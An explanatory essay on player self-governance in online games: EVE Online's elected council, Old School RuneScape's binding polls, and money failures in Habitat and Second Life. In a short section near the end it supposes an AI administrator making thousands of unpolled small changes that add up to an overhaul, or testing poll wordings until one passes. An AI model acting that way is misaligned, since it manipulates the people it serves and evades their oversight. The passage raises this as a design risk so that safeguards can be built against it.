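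The council could still get changes made by bringing proposals to CCP. Engadget's *EVE Online developers speak about player-elected councils*, which covered a 2009 talk, described meetings in Reykjavik where CCP accepted or rejected each proposal and had to explain each decision. The council persuaded developers to let players group their weapons, which the developers had thought unworkable. It also won a new mining ship and heavier consequences for unlawful attacks on other players. But CCP had no deadline for building what it accepted. One council member told Ireland that at one point the council had submitted over 150 issues and CCP had dealt with perhaps ten.

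CCP Games' *The Council of Stellar Management* sets out the current rules, which provide for twelve members. Players elect ten, and CCP picks two more from the other candidates in the top 20. Members serve for about a year, and after three terms they must sit out for a year. CCP pays for them to attend a five-day summit in Iceland; the old white paper promised at least two summits per term. Each member signs a non-disclosure agreement and in return sees plans long before other players do. CCP can dismiss anyone who breaks that agreement or the code of conduct.

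Confidentiality makes candid discussion possible, since no company would show unfinished work to people who might publish it. It also makes representatives hard to judge, because a member who talked CCP out of a bad idea usually can't say so, and therefore looks much the same to outsiders as one who sat silently through every meeting.

The oversight that Pétursson promised has mostly disappeared. The current rules describe the council as a body that advises on game development. Members who suspect misconduct by a colleague or the company must report it to the council's manager, who is a CCP employee. This leaves the council, which CCP created after an insider cheated, with no independent way to catch another insider who cheats.

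### How the ranked vote works

Until 2013 each account could vote for one candidate and those with the most votes won, a system that wasted many votes. In 2012, according to CCP Games' *CSM 7*, the most popular of the fourteen winners received 10,058 votes and the least popular received 1,282. Thousands of the leader's supporters could have voted for someone else and he would still have won a seat. Votes for losing candidates also had no influence on the result.

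CCP switched to the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota of votes. With *V* valid ballots and *S* seats, the quota is usually the smallest whole number greater than *V* / (*S* + 1), which is just high enough that no more than *S* candidates can reach it. Any votes a winner has beyond the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If seats remain and nobody else reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next name on it. EVE uses a variant called Wright's system, which restarts the count whenever a candidate drops out.

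Suppose 100 players vote to fill two seats. An alliance with 44 voters runs two candidates, A and B, and its voters rank both at the top. The other 56 voters split among three unaffiliated candidates, C, D and E. Under the old rules, A and B would take both seats with 23 and 21 votes, although most players voted for other candidates.

Under the new rules the quota is 34, the next whole number above 100 / 3. Nobody has that many first choices, so E drops out. Let's say all of E's voters put C next and D third, and all of C's voters put D next.

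| Candidate | First choices | Recount without E | After C's surplus moves | Recount without B and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (alliance) | 23 | 23 | 23 | 44 |
| B (alliance) | 21 | 21 | 21 | out |
| C | 20 | 37 | 34 | 37 |
| D | 19 | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| E | 17 | out | out | out |

C now has 37 votes, three more than the quota. Each of C's 37 ballots passes 3/37 of a vote to D, which lifts D to 22. That is not enough for the second seat, so B, who has the fewest votes, drops out. B's voters all ranked A next. On the final recount A and C are both above 34, so the alliance gets one seat and the unaffiliated voters get the other.

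The alliance no longer gets a bonus for splitting its votes neatly, but it keeps a share that matches its size. Real elections work the same way on a larger scale. Imperium News' *CSM 17 Results Announced* lists an initial quota of 2,661 out of 30,814 votes for the ten elected seats in 2022, and five candidates reached it in the first round. When CCP first used the system in 2013, it calculated that the share of votes that affected the result rose from 53 to 85.1 percent.

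Outsiders can check the count in council elections. In *CSM 14 has been elected!* (2019), CCP Dopamine invited players to review the ballot data and run the counting script themselves. Players had less access to CCP's staff investigations, where they saw only the records the company chose to publish. Checking the count doesn't prove that every ballot came from a different person, and CCP doesn't claim it does, since a player with several subscriptions gets several votes.

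### The summer of 2011

The council faced its hardest test when CCP tried to make more money from its players. In 2011 the company released Incarna, an expansion five years in the making, which gave each player a human figure and a room to walk around in. CCP sold clothes and accessories for the figures, including a monocle that cost $68. Then an internal newsletter leaked. One article, headed "Greed is Good?", proposed extending such sales to the rest of the game. Players who had spent years earning an advantage in combat feared that others would soon be able to buy one.

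The council had warned CCP about Incarna the previous winter. When the company ignored the warning, members published an open letter about the growing rift, with little effect. A new council took over that spring. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) noted that organized voting by alliances had secured several of the council's seats. The chairman, Alexander Gianturco, who played as The Mittani, led one of the largest alliances. As protests spread inside the game, CCP flew the new members to Iceland for an emergency summit, which ended with a show of unity between the two sides.

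It did not last. CCP's staff tried to insert marketing language into the minutes of the summit, and the council members refused to approve them. Non-disclosure agreements prevented the members from explaining the dispute, but they could say that they were very unhappy with CCP, and several of them knew journalists who covered the game. The minutes came out late, and many readers concluded that CCP meant to carry on regardless. Barely three weeks later, the company had lost about 8 percent of its accounts. Pétursson apologized to the players, saying that he had been arrogant and had stopped listening, and promised to focus on spaceships again. CCP also laid off a fifth of its staff.

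The company changed course against its wishes, but it is unclear how much credit the council deserves. The previous winter's council had the same formal powers and made the same complaint, and CCP ignored it. But by autumn, the press was paying attention and customers were leaving. One person Ireland interviewed said that CCP only responded to the media. CCP was also unusually vulnerable financially, because it was using EVE's income to develop two other games in a country that had barely begun to recover from the collapse of its banks.

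Gianturco saw it differently. Game Developer's *Letting players govern* (2012) summarized an article in which he argued that the council could focus players' dissatisfaction and hurt the company's finances. Ireland largely accepted this, but her account of the crisis draws heavily on one of his blog posts, so it is not independent of his.

Most likely, the council made the protest more effective but could not have won alone. Angry players might have canceled their subscriptions anyway. But the council members, who were in the meeting with CCP, could tell players that the company had not yet listened, and by refusing to sign the minutes they denied it an endorsement it badly wanted. This worked because players believed the members, and they would probably not have cared if a council appointed by CCP had refused to sign.

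### Influence and who has it

For her fieldwork in 2012, Ireland joined a player corporation and interviewed developers, voters and council members. She found that council members, who could not command CCP, had learned to influence it through their access to developers. One member, Hans Jagerblitzen, wrote, "Influence is our greatest asset, and it is earned, not granted." The 2011 council gave up its weekly meetings and its votes on players' proposals, which had mostly added to a list that CCP neglected. Instead, its members talked to developers all day in a private chat channel.

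The next council tried to make this access routine. CCP already had a procedure for consulting "stakeholders", the people a project is supposed to benefit, and had promised the council that status without working out what it would involve. In a trial, council members worked directly with a development team on a feature that let players place bounties on each other. They gave their advice while the developers could still change their plans.

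Closer cooperation meant more secrecy. Developers spoke more freely when they knew that neither players nor their own bosses would read what they said, so voters could not see the most useful conversations. Few of Ireland's informants minded. Alliances in EVE usually have autocratic leaders, because open debate is slow and rivals plant spies everywhere, and players expected their council to behave like a good alliance leader. Many people thought the secretive council of 2011 was the most productive yet. Its successor published more than a hundred pages of minutes, but people were already calling it a failure a quarter of the way through its term.

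EVE's voters rewarded council members for conflict they could see. They had few ways to reward a member who had quietly prevented a conflict, and they could not easily tell whether a member had become too friendly with the company. This is a problem if elections are meant to keep representatives honest.

An older complaint is that the council serves the big alliances. One of Ireland's informants called it "a democracy for the large alliance leaders, not for players". Critics argued that these leaders would use their seats to preserve the game rules that had made them powerful. Ordinary players who logged in for a few hours a week had no organization to back them as candidates and often saw no reason to vote. Turnout fell from 16.63 percent in 2012 to 12.12 percent in 2013, after the ranked ballot had made voting more complicated.

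CCP's developers were relaxed about this, because alliance leaders had seen more of the game than casual players and so gave more useful advice. By contrast, few members of the council that preceded the 2011 crisis had much experience of EVE's lawless regions, where the alliances fight, and one source thought the council's advice on those regions had done harm. One developer said he wanted fair representation only for those who voted, and that people who organized deserved better results. Council members added that they agreed on most questions once they sat down to work, whatever wars their alliances were fighting; one put the figure at 95 to 98 percent.

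These replies make a good case that alliance leaders are competent advisers, but they don't answer the complaint. Members could agree on 95 percent of questions and still protect their alliances on the few that decide who holds power. Their expertise in large wars also doesn't help CCP learn what a player who never joins one would like to change.

The alliances gave the council its independence. The 2011 members could defy CCP because they had thousands of followers and press contacts that they didn't owe to the company. A panel of randomly chosen casual players would have represented EVE's population better, but CCP could have ignored it more easily. The ranked ballot is a reasonable compromise because it lets the alliances keep their strength while making it harder for them to win more than their share of seats.

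### The council member CCP banned by mistake

The case of Brisc Rubal, a council member, makes independence look more fragile. In April 2019 CCP expelled him from the council and permanently banned him from the game, publicly accusing him of leaking confidential information that other players had used for their own gain. He denied it. Within weeks CCP reexamined the evidence, cleared him, lifted the ban and apologized.

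CCP deserves credit for admitting the mistake quickly and publicly. But the company had acted as accuser, investigator and judge in a case about its own secrets. Its white paper had prescribed immediate dismissal for any serious breach of confidentiality, with no "first strikes", so a wrong finding brought the heaviest penalty at once. Members had no outside body to appeal to. Brisc Rubal could protest in public and had a position that made people listen, but an ordinary player facing the same accusation would have had neither advantage.

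CCP dealt leniently and privately with one of its own developers in 2006, although it had solid evidence against him. In 2019 it severely and publicly punished a player representative on weak evidence. Two cases thirteen years apart don't establish a pattern, especially since CCP tightened its rules in response to the first. But an independent reviewer could have helped in both cases by objecting to the silence in 2006 and the haste in 2019.

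Banning a council member also deprives his voters of their representative and shows his colleagues what may happen to them if the company misreads a conversation. In its current rules, CCP promises never to require members to support its views, but it alone decides whether to dismiss a member.

### The council in 2026

Interest in the elections has recovered. The Nosy Gamer's *Fun Facts About CSM 16 Election Results* (2021) put the record at 59,109 votes, in 2012, and the total had fallen to 38,086 by 2021. In November 2025 it reached 49,870, the second-highest ever, according to CCP Games' *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025). These figures probably overstate the number of voters, because some players have several accounts, but many players evidently still think voting is worth their time.

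The latest election ended in November 2026 with 53 candidates on the ballot. By then the company had renamed itself Fenris Creations, and its game had become a research site for Google DeepMind. A long-time player who blogs as wilhelm2451 had mixed feelings about the two seats the company fills. *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* (2026) says the seats let the company add viewpoints the council lacks, or people who will repeat what the company has already decided. The suspicion is understandable, but the company can only choose from candidates who finished 11th to 20th, so it can't appoint someone with no support. Two members out of twelve also can't outvote the rest, though council votes rarely matter.

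A page of rules on the company's website has replaced the white paper. The rules don't require the company to consult the council before changing them, or to follow its advice on anything else. The council's remit also excludes the business that supports the game, although business decisions such as layoffs can shape a virtual world as much as any rule change. The Nosy Gamer's *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, the company announced it was cutting 25 jobs in Reykjavik, on top of nine earlier that month.

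Experienced voters have lowered their expectations of the council. In *Friday EVE Online Bullet Points about the Next Expansion, CSM21 Voting, and Other Items* (2026), wilhelm2451 advised readers to avoid candidates who promised to make the company do things and to prefer those who wanted to stop it from doing "more dumb things". In the blogger's view, both kinds "nearly never" succeeded, though the second did so slightly more often.

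## How Old School RuneScape let players veto changes

EVE's elected council could advise the company but could not stop it. Players of Old School RuneScape, a fantasy game run by the British company Jagex, have been able to veto most large changes since 2013. Jagex writes each proposal and adds it to the game only if enough subscribers vote yes. Jagex has lost votes it wanted to win and accepted the result. It has also kept many decisions off the ballot, and in 2022 it lowered the share of yes votes needed to pass a proposal without a vote on that change.

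### Changes nobody voted for

The original RuneScape opened in 2001. In 2007 Jagex removed free trade and the Wilderness, an area where players could attack and loot each other. Caoili (2011) reported that the company wanted to stop scams, bots (programs that play the game automatically) and "gold farming", which means gathering in-game gold to sell for real money. Sellers could deliver the gold through a lopsided trade or a staged fight. Jagex therefore blocked trades in which one side gained much more than the other, capped the stakes in duels and ended combat in the Wilderness, as Engadget explained. The trade limits also prevented honest players from giving valuable gifts to friends.

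Three years later, Jagex believed it could catch cheats in other ways and asked players whether they wanted the old rules back. It started with a petition, which gathered 1.2 million votes in less than a day according to Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade Referendum*. The referendum then ran for three weeks, and Jagex's *RuneScape Referendum* put the total at well over 1.2 million votes, with 91 percent in favor. Free trade and the Wilderness returned on February 1, 2011. The vote is poor evidence that Jagex would obey its players, because it asked them only once it was willing to bring the old rules back.

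Jagex then overhauled the game's combat, and many players hated the result. A Jagex director admits in GamesRadar+'s *Jagex cancels MMO reset RuneScape Reignited after player backlash* that the company hadn't listened to feedback at the time and needed over a decade to recover. In 2013, Jagex offered to reopen a 2007 copy of the game if enough paying members voted for it. Players would have preferred the 2006 version, but PC Gamer reported that Jagex no longer had a copy and that an employee had found the 2007 server in a desk drawer.

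Under Jagex's offer, as PC Gamer described it at the time, 50,000 votes guaranteed the servers, 250,000 a small development team, and 500,000 a full team with no extra charge. The final count was 449,351. Announcing the result in the post *Old School RuneScape*, Jagex chief executive Mark Gerhard still waived the extra $5 fee for at least six months. He also promised that the company would make no design changes to the game unless the community had voted on them first.

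### From pitch to release

Jagex's staff write the questions. In 2013 they drew up a shortlist from discussions on the game's forum. Players still influence the agenda by asking for changes, but they can't put a question on the ballot as LambdaMOO's players could. Under Jagex's *Polling charter*, voters must be paying members who have played for at least 25 hours and reached a total level of 300 in the skills their characters train, such as fishing and woodcutting. A proposal passes if more than 70 percent of those who answer say yes.

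Since 2022 a large project has usually faced two votes:

1. Jagex publishes a short pitch and holds a "greenlight" poll on the idea.
2. If the idea passes, developers start building it and consult players about rewards and other details.
3. Jagex holds a second vote on the details that the charter says it must poll. Jagex's *Poll System Improvements* calls such votes "lock-in" polls and describes them as commitments.
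4. Developers finish the work and release it.

Jagex can ask players again about a proposal they have rejected. More than 100,000 people voted in the first content poll, in March 2013, and a plan for worlds without members-only items missed the 75 percent that Jagex then required. Forum posts showed that many voters had misunderstood the plan, so in Jagex's *First Old School RuneScape Content Poll* (2013) two developers apologized, explained it properly and said they would ask again. That seems fair, but if a company can repeat a poll as often as it likes, players have to reject a proposal every time to keep it out of the game.

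The charter also lists what Jagex will not poll: seasonal events, temporary game modes, graphics, bug fixes, tutorials, membership prices, changes for disabled players, and changes to the polling system. Most of these exemptions are reasonable. For example, a better tutorial would help new players, who can't vote yet.

The exemption most open to interpretation covers "integrity and balancing changes". Jagex says that protecting the game sometimes requires changes most voters would reject, such as cutting a reward that turned out to be far too generous. This is reasonable, since players are unlikely to vote away a source of easy money. But the exemption also covers popular features that make large parts of the game redundant, and only Jagex decides when a feature does that.

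### Sailing under two thresholds

In August 2023 Jagex asked players whether to add Sailing, which would be the game's first new skill and would let them captain ships. Jagex's *Summer Summit 2023* (2023) records 112,976 yes votes, 44,153 no votes and 4,252 skips. Skipped answers don't count, so 71.9 percent voted in favor.

Sailing's result fell between 70 and 75 percent, so it would have failed ten months earlier, before Jagex cut the threshold from 75 to 70 percent in the autumn of 2022. Two other proposals with majority support would have failed under either threshold. One was Warding, a skill that players rejected in 2019, according to Jagex's *Warding Poll Results* (2019). The other was a 2026 plan to create a separate type of cannonball for ships, which appears in Jagex's *The Winter Summit Poll*.

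| Proposal | Yes | No | Share in favor | Yes votes needed at 75% | Yes votes needed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warding (2019) | 82,633 | 41,726 | 66.4% | 93,270 | 87,052 |
| Sailing (2023) | 112,976 | 44,153 | 71.9% | 117,847 | 109,991 |
| Ship cannonballs (2026) | 39,310 | 19,676 | 66.6% | 44,240 | 41,291 |

Under the old rule, 4,871 people would have had to switch from no to yes for Sailing to pass. If Jagex had counted skipped answers in the total, Sailing would have cleared 70 percent by just nine votes.

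Publishing the count lets outsiders catch mistakes. Jagex's *Sailing Poll Results Summary* addressed "the 21,000 of you" who had voted no, less than half the number on the official results page. The same summary reported only about 62 percent support among players with the highest skill totals. Those players had spent the longest in the game, and Sailing would have failed under both rules if only their votes had counted.

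### When Jagex kept its word

Warding is the clearest evidence that the polls bind the company. Jagex dropped the skill after its poll failed, even though it had already designed the skill, two-thirds of voters wanted it, and the poll was the largest the game had held on new content. In the same year, Jagex ended a poll on partnerships early because players were clearly against them, and it later regretted the time it had spent designing cosmetic rewards for them. The polls continued after these defeats, so they pass the test that LambdaMOO's ballots failed.

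The polls still work. After the cannonball plan failed in 2026, Jagex returned to the original problem, that ships used too much ammunition. The *Sailing Cannonball Facility Poll* offered a device with a 60 percent chance of saving each cannonball fired. A developer whose players reject a change has to find a version they like better, which is probably good for the game. The vetoes haven't ruined the business. PC Gamer reported in 2026 that Old School was setting subscriber records 13 years after it opened.

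Jagex has also broken its word. Around 2020 it gave players a weapon, Vesta's longsword, that had already failed in the polls. An employee posting as JagexSween admitted this, denied any plan to undermine the polls and wished the company had acted differently. The episode fits Bartle's point about operators who promise to obey their players, because Jagex could add the sword whenever it chose and risked only angering its customers.

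The change of threshold was a more serious breach. In 2014, Jagex's *Old School Poll Survey* told players that any change to the polling system would itself need 75 percent in a poll. Eight years later, Jagex's *Polling Changes* announced the cut to 70 percent without a vote, along with the charter that exempted the polling system from polls. The company cited early results from its annual survey, in which most respondents supported its new approach, but a survey is a much weaker test than the vote it had promised. The next poll used the new threshold, and within a year Sailing had passed because of it.

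### Money stays off the ballot

Jagex used to let players vote on parts of its business. Its *F2P Poll Now Open* (2015) invited them to decide whether Old School should have a permanent free version and whether to introduce bonds, items that one player buys with real money and another can redeem for membership. The charter now exempts membership and bond prices from polls because, Jagex says, it depends on this income and has to cope with inflation and exchange rates. Voters might well refuse every increase, which could leave Jagex unable to cover its costs and therefore unable to keep its other promises.

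Jagex did hold a vote on a source of income in the original RuneScape, which it still runs alongside Old School. In 2025 it proposed removing Treasure Hunter, a daily prize draw for which players could buy extra keys. The proposal needed 100,000 votes, and Jagex told players in *Vote On The Future of Treasure Hunter, MTX & RuneScape*, "We want this to pass." It passed with over 120,000 votes, according to Jagex's *The Players Have Spoken!* (2025), and Jagex set January 19, 2026 as the removal date. The company gave up income, but as in the trade referendum, it was asking permission for something it already wanted to do.

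Players have stopped Jagex just as effectively by protesting without a vote. In October 2026 Jagex announced RuneScape Reignited, a fresh start for the older game, with new characters and a separate economy. Veterans objected that they would have to leave their accounts behind, and some resented paying for a second membership. Parrish (2026), in *Veteran Players Manage To Kill New RuneScape In Just Two Weeks*, reported that the company canceled the project within the month. It is therefore hard to say how much of Jagex's restraint in Old School comes from the polls and how much from the memory of the combat overhaul. The polls do let players object before a change arrives without having to organize a revolt.

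### Who can block whom

A 70 percent threshold favors leaving things as they are, sometimes with absurd results. Jagex once asked players whether to quieten the Nail Beasts, monsters with a painfully loud attack. GamesRadar+ reported that 59.8 percent of voters said yes, so Jagex left the volume unchanged and asked players to help it understand the result.

Jagex based its case against the old 75 percent threshold on low turnout. Fewer than 6 percent of active members usually vote, so a quarter of voters, or 1.5 percent of active members, could block a proposal. The arithmetic is right, but it barely supports Jagex's remedy of a 70 percent threshold, which raises the blocking share only to 1.8 percent. Higher turnout would make more difference. These players also chose some bias towards the past when they came to Old School to escape an overhaul, and a simple majority would have made another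 overhaul easier.

Small groups have a stronger complaint. A supermajority rule protects them from changes they dislike, but it also makes it harder for them to get anything of their own. Suppose that 10 percent of voters enjoy fighting other players and all of them want a new reward. To reach 70 percent, they also need two-thirds of everyone else, who have no use for the reward and may dislike the people asking for it. Jagex acknowledged suspicions of "spite voting" by players who only fight monsters in *Polling PvP Updates* (2019).

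One answer is to let only the affected players vote. According to Jagex's *Old School Polls*, 66.5 percent of voters supported this idea in 2017, short of the required 75 percent. By 2022 Jagex was trying it anyway, and its *The PvP Arena* (2022) explained to excluded players why they couldn't vote. Jagex had sensibly proposed in 2017 that everyone should vote if a change affects the wider game or gives one group an advantage over others. In early 2026, it let only "Ultimate Ironman" players, who choose to play under very restrictive rules, decide whether to lift their own limits on ships' cargo. About 1,300 of them answered, and 88.6 percent agreed. Jagex decides which players count as affected, and harder cases depend on that decision.

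### Whoever writes the question

Jagex's control over the agenda can matter more than the threshold. Before Sailing went to a yes-or-no vote, players chose between three possible skills. Dexerto's *Sailing skill wins OSRS community poll 15 years after being teased* reported 34.7 percent for Sailing and 34.5 percent for Shamanism, a gap of 591 players. Jagex spent the following months refining Sailing alone. It considered a tiebreaker, but its *New Skill Pitches Poll Results* explained that the second result would probably be just as close and that Jagex disliked setting two popular ideas against each other. Neither reason is very convincing. Shamanism might have won more than 71.9 percent in a yes-or-no vote, but Jagex never held one.

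Players also objected that Jagex had placed the Sailing question in the middle of a long poll full of popular additions. The company replied that a big poll attracts more voters and so gives a more representative result. This poll did draw 161,381 voters, compared with 56,079 for the first poll under the new threshold. Jagex had also spent months promoting Sailing with videos and blog posts. It was entitled to argue for its own design, but opponents had no comparable way to reach every voter.

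Players can lose influence when a vote comes too late or too early. Jagex conceded in 2022 that its detailed polls had offered "an illusion of choice", because it had often done half the work before the vote and could change little. Voting earlier solves that problem but gives the company more freedom afterwards. Under the old system, players approved a raid called Tombs of Amascut "as described in the blog". Jagex's example of a new-style question is only whether to add a raid for one to eight players. Players who vote yes have agreed to very little, and the second poll covers only the details that Jagex selects.

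### What users of an AI-run service could vote on

Binding votes suit changes that can be described in a paragraph, can wait a week and affect most of the voters. They work best as vetoes. When players rejected Warding, Jagex only had to leave the skill out of the game, and anyone could log in and check that it had. On a service with an AI administrator, users could vote in the same way on whether the system may, for example, read private messages or impose permanent bans without human approval. Checking would be harder, because users can't see whether the system is reading messages, so someone independent would need access to its logs.

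Votes are a bad way to decide individual cases. Whether a particular player cheated depends on evidence that most voters haven't seen, and an unpopular player would lose. A week-long poll also can't deal with a bug that lets people copy gold, or protect disabled users whom the majority finds inconvenient. For those decisions, a service needs emergency powers with a later review, and some rights that no vote can remove.

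Jagex makes small changes without a poll and says it has reversed the ones that players seriously objected to. That is manageable when a human team makes the changes, but an AI administrator could make thousands of adjustments a day, each too minor to poll, that together amount to an overhaul users would have rejected. Users could instead vote on limits, such as how far prices or rewards may move in a month before the system must ask them. Somebody other than the AI administrator should decide which changes count as small, and users should be able to put their own questions on the ballot. Otherwise the system could test hundreds of wordings and choose the one most likely to pass.

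The voting rules need protection too. In 2014, Jagex rightly promised that changing the voting system would require the same 75 percent vote as changing the game. To make such a promise binding, an operator would have to give someone outside the company the power to enforce it.

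## How currencies failed in Habitat and Second Life

Operators tend to manage money on their own authority because a week-long poll is too slow to stop a bug that copies gold. In 1986, Habitat's designers mispriced two goods, and a few players exploited the error to quintuple the world's money supply in one night. Second Life's currency held its value through 2007, but residents lost about $750,000 in a bank that the operator had declined to supervise.

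### Sources and sinks

An operator creates money by changing numbers in a database. Designers call the ways money enters a world sources and the ways it leaves sinks. In Second Life, where residents build and sell almost everything, Linden Lab issues a currency called the Linden dollar (L$). The company's founder, Philip Rosedale, in *Adventures of the Linden Dollar*, names two sources: weekly allowances, or stipends, and sales of new currency on the open market. The sinks are mostly small fees, such as the charge for uploading an image. A payment from one resident to another moves money without changing the total, so:

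*new money supply = old money supply + sources − sinks*

Somebody has to decide how much money to add or remove. In a forum post, Linden Lab (2005) told residents that it watched the exchange rate against the US dollar, land prices, the number of new users and the prices of ordinary goods. It had noticed gradual inflation, so it was halving one bonus and would stop paying for events that weren't educational. These changes would reduce new money by about L$4.5 million a month, roughly a quarter of the company's economic incentives.

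Shops that run on the operator's code are also sources and sinks. When a player buys a lamp from a vending machine, the money disappears. When the player sells the lamp back, the code creates money to pay for it. Normally the machine pays less than it charged, so each round trip destroys a little money. But if an item costs *p* and the machine buys it back for a higher price *q*, each round trip creates *q* − *p*. Any player can spend the proceeds on more of the same item, multiplying their money by *q*/*p* with each round trip.

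### Dolls and crystal balls

In *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, Morningstar and Farmer (1990) described a pricing mistake they made in Habitat, an early graphical world they had designed. Players reached it by telephone line from a Commodore 64 home computer. Each player started with 2,000 tokens and received 100 more each day they logged in. To make shopping more interesting, the designers gave each vending machine its own prices. Pawn machines were supposed to buy goods back at a discount, but in two cases the designers had set the vending price below what a pawn machine paid.

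| Item | Price at the vending machine | Price at the pawn machine | Tokens created per item | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doll | 75 | 100 | 25 | 33% |
| Crystal ball | 18,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 | 67% |

One night a few players spent all their money on dolls and carried them across town to the pawn machine. They went back and forth for hours until they could afford a crystal ball, and then did the same with crystal balls. A player who began with 2,000 tokens and could carry any number of items would have 19,725 tokens after eight trips with dolls, and 271,725 after six more with crystal balls. Saving that much from the daily allowance would take more than seven years.

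Habitat's designers, Morningstar and Farmer, found out the next morning, when their daily database report showed that the money supply had quintupled overnight. They suspected a software bug and wondered why nobody had reported one. Then they found a few enormous bank balances and wrote to the two richest players, who replied, "We got it fair and square!" and refused to explain how. The designers had to plead with them before finding and correcting the prices.

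That stopped the printing but left at least three players with hundreds of thousands of tokens each. The designers seem to have let the players keep the money rather than deleting it, and the players spent much of it on treasure hunts for everyone else. This was lucky, since they could just as easily have hoarded the tokens. Habitat's economy also limited the damage. The designers set the vending machine prices, so extra tokens could not push them up, and Morningstar and Farmer describe no market where players could sell tokens for dollars.

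Leaving the money alone could also be defended as fair, because the players had only used the machines as the designers had built them. A dispute over a gun shows how badly players could take a reversal. A system operator was playing a character called DEATH, who carried a gun that killed in one shot. When another player killed DEATH and took the gun, the operator threatened to cancel the player's account. The player gave the gun back, but he and his friends were upset. The next time somebody took the gun, the designers stayed in character and paid a ransom of 10,000 tokens for it in the center of town, and the crowd that gathered loved the event.

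The designers Morningstar and Farmer spent weeks building a treasure hunt they expected to last for days. One player found the crucial clue in 15 minutes and finished in about eight hours, before many others had started. They concluded from experiences like this, "Detailed central planning is impossible; don't even try." They found that they had more influence when they stopped directing players and began helping them with whatever they were already doing.

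The treasure hunt supports that conclusion better than the dolls do. Nobody could have predicted how thousands of people would spend an evening, but a simple program could have checked that no pawn machine paid more for an item than the cheapest vending machine charged. The operator also caught the mistake through a central statistic. Morningstar and Farmer never wanted to give players control of the underlying code, and warned other designers that "You can't trust anyone" with it. Players can decide what to do with their money while the operator closely tracks the money supply.

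### Casinos in Second Life

Second Life's Linden dollars were much closer to real money than Habitat's tokens were. Residents could trade them for US dollars on Linden Lab's own exchange, the LindeX, at about 270 to the dollar. But the contract defined the currency as a "limited license right" that the company had no duty to redeem. MIT Technology Review (2007) concluded that Linden dollars were real money for as long as Linden Lab allowed them to be.

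By 2007 Second Life had hundreds of casinos. The United States had passed a new law against online gambling the previous autumn, but Linden Lab said it had received no clear guidance, according to Out-Law. Early in 2007 the company invited the FBI to look around. The FBI raised no concerns, according to Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl a brief history of Second Life 2007* (2010), although many people came to believe that an FBI investigation had forced the company to ban gambling.

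On July 25, 2007, Linden Lab banned betting on games of chance and sports, as AFP (2007) reported. The company cited US law and the conflicting gambling rules of other countries, in a statement quoted by Dr. Dobb's. Linden Lab's *Policy Regarding Wagering in Second Life* also mentions the rules of credit card associations. The ban took effect at once, and casino owners got no compensation.

Estimates of the economic damage vary. MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007) put gambling at about 5 percent of the economy. An Associated Press story, published by CTV News as *Economist saves Second Life from financial crisis*, reported that daily transactions fell from about $2 million to $1 million. In HeraldNet's version of the story, *‘Second life’ shows how to withstand a crisis*, the company's finance chief, John Zdanowski, said that gambling mattered less than this drop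 implied. He was probably right, because a gambler can bet the same money dozens of times in an evening, and each bet adds to the transaction total.

### The run on Ginko

Many of the machines marked "Bank" in Second Life's casinos and other busy places belonged to Ginko Financial, whose head used the name Nicholas Portocarrero and wouldn't reveal who he was. A commentary published by the University of Illinois in early 2007 described obvious warning signs in the business. Ginko claimed deposits of about L$114 million, then worth $420,581, and promised interest of 0.1 percent a day, which compounds to 44 percent a year. At that rate, its debt to depositors would double in under two years even without new deposits. Ginko's website claimed it earned the interest by lending to trustworthy borrowers, but Portocarrero told Reuters the bank was "essentially loaning the money to itself right now."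 He kept about 5 percent of deposits in reserve, sometimes less.

Rosedale saw no need for regulation. He compared Ginko to Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which makes small unsecured loans to poor people, and expected Second Life's bankers to stay honest for fear of losing their reputations. The Illinois commentary pointed out that he had the comparison backwards. Grameen trusts its borrowers and bears the risk itself, whereas Ginko's depositors had to trust an anonymous man who could close his account and vanish.

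Within two days of the gambling ban, so many people wanted their money back that Ginko suspended withdrawals and then limited them. The legal blog Virtually Blind (2007) reported that Portocarrero called it a "bank run" and told depositors to calm down. Ginko later converted the deposits into "perpetual bonds", which soon fell sharply in value and ceased to exist in October.

MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007) named some of the people who lost money. Stephanie Roberts, who worked for a parks service near Chicago, lost L$39,000, or $144. She hosted a bingo-like game in Second Life for L$100 an hour plus tips, so her loss equaled 390 hours of pay before tips. Rick Jones, a retired navy technician, lost $460, and others reported losing thousands. A lawyer estimated total losses of up to $700,000. The European Central Bank (ECB) later put the total at about $750,000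 in *Virtual currency schemes* (2012).

The gambling ban probably determined when Ginko collapsed, but it doesn't explain well why the losses were so large. A bank with sound loans can run short of cash and still repay depositors later. On the fourth day of the run, Virtually Blind's *Ginko Bank Run Update* noted that Ginko had apparently sold no real-world assets while it was closed, and suggested that it had none to sell. If so, most of the money was gone before Linden Lab banned gambling, and a later ban would have given Ginko time to attract more depositors.

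Linden Lab chose to stay out of residents' finances, although it had acted quickly to protect its own land auctions. In 2006 it confiscated a trader's holdings over those auctions, and he sued. After Ginko fell, Ginsu Yoon, a vice president at Linden Lab, said residents should take the same care as anywhere else on the internet and use the available tools to find people they could trust. But residents had no tool for seeing what Ginko owned. They set up their own exchange commission and business bureau, but as one lawyer told MIT Technology Review, such watchdogs can warn people but can't compensate them.

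### The bank rule

In January 2008 Linden Lab changed its policy and told in-world banks to produce a government registration or charter by January 22 or stop offering interest. The announcement, which Creativeshed's *Virtual banking* (2008) reprinted, said that several banks had defaulted since Ginko's collapse, and that such banks often promised 20, 40 or even 60 percent a year. Princeton CITP's *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators* called the rule a significant step because virtual worlds had until then tried to avoid entanglement with outside regulation.

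Linden Lab's charter requirement for Second Life banks worked as a ban. Llewelyn (2008), in *No More Banking!*, a resident's commentary, pointed out that a charter was practically impossible to get in almost any country. Linden Lab's *Policy regarding inworld banks* says the company knows of no chartered bank doing business in Second Life. It also says Linden Lab didn't write its own banking rules because it "can't and won't become a virtual banking regulator."

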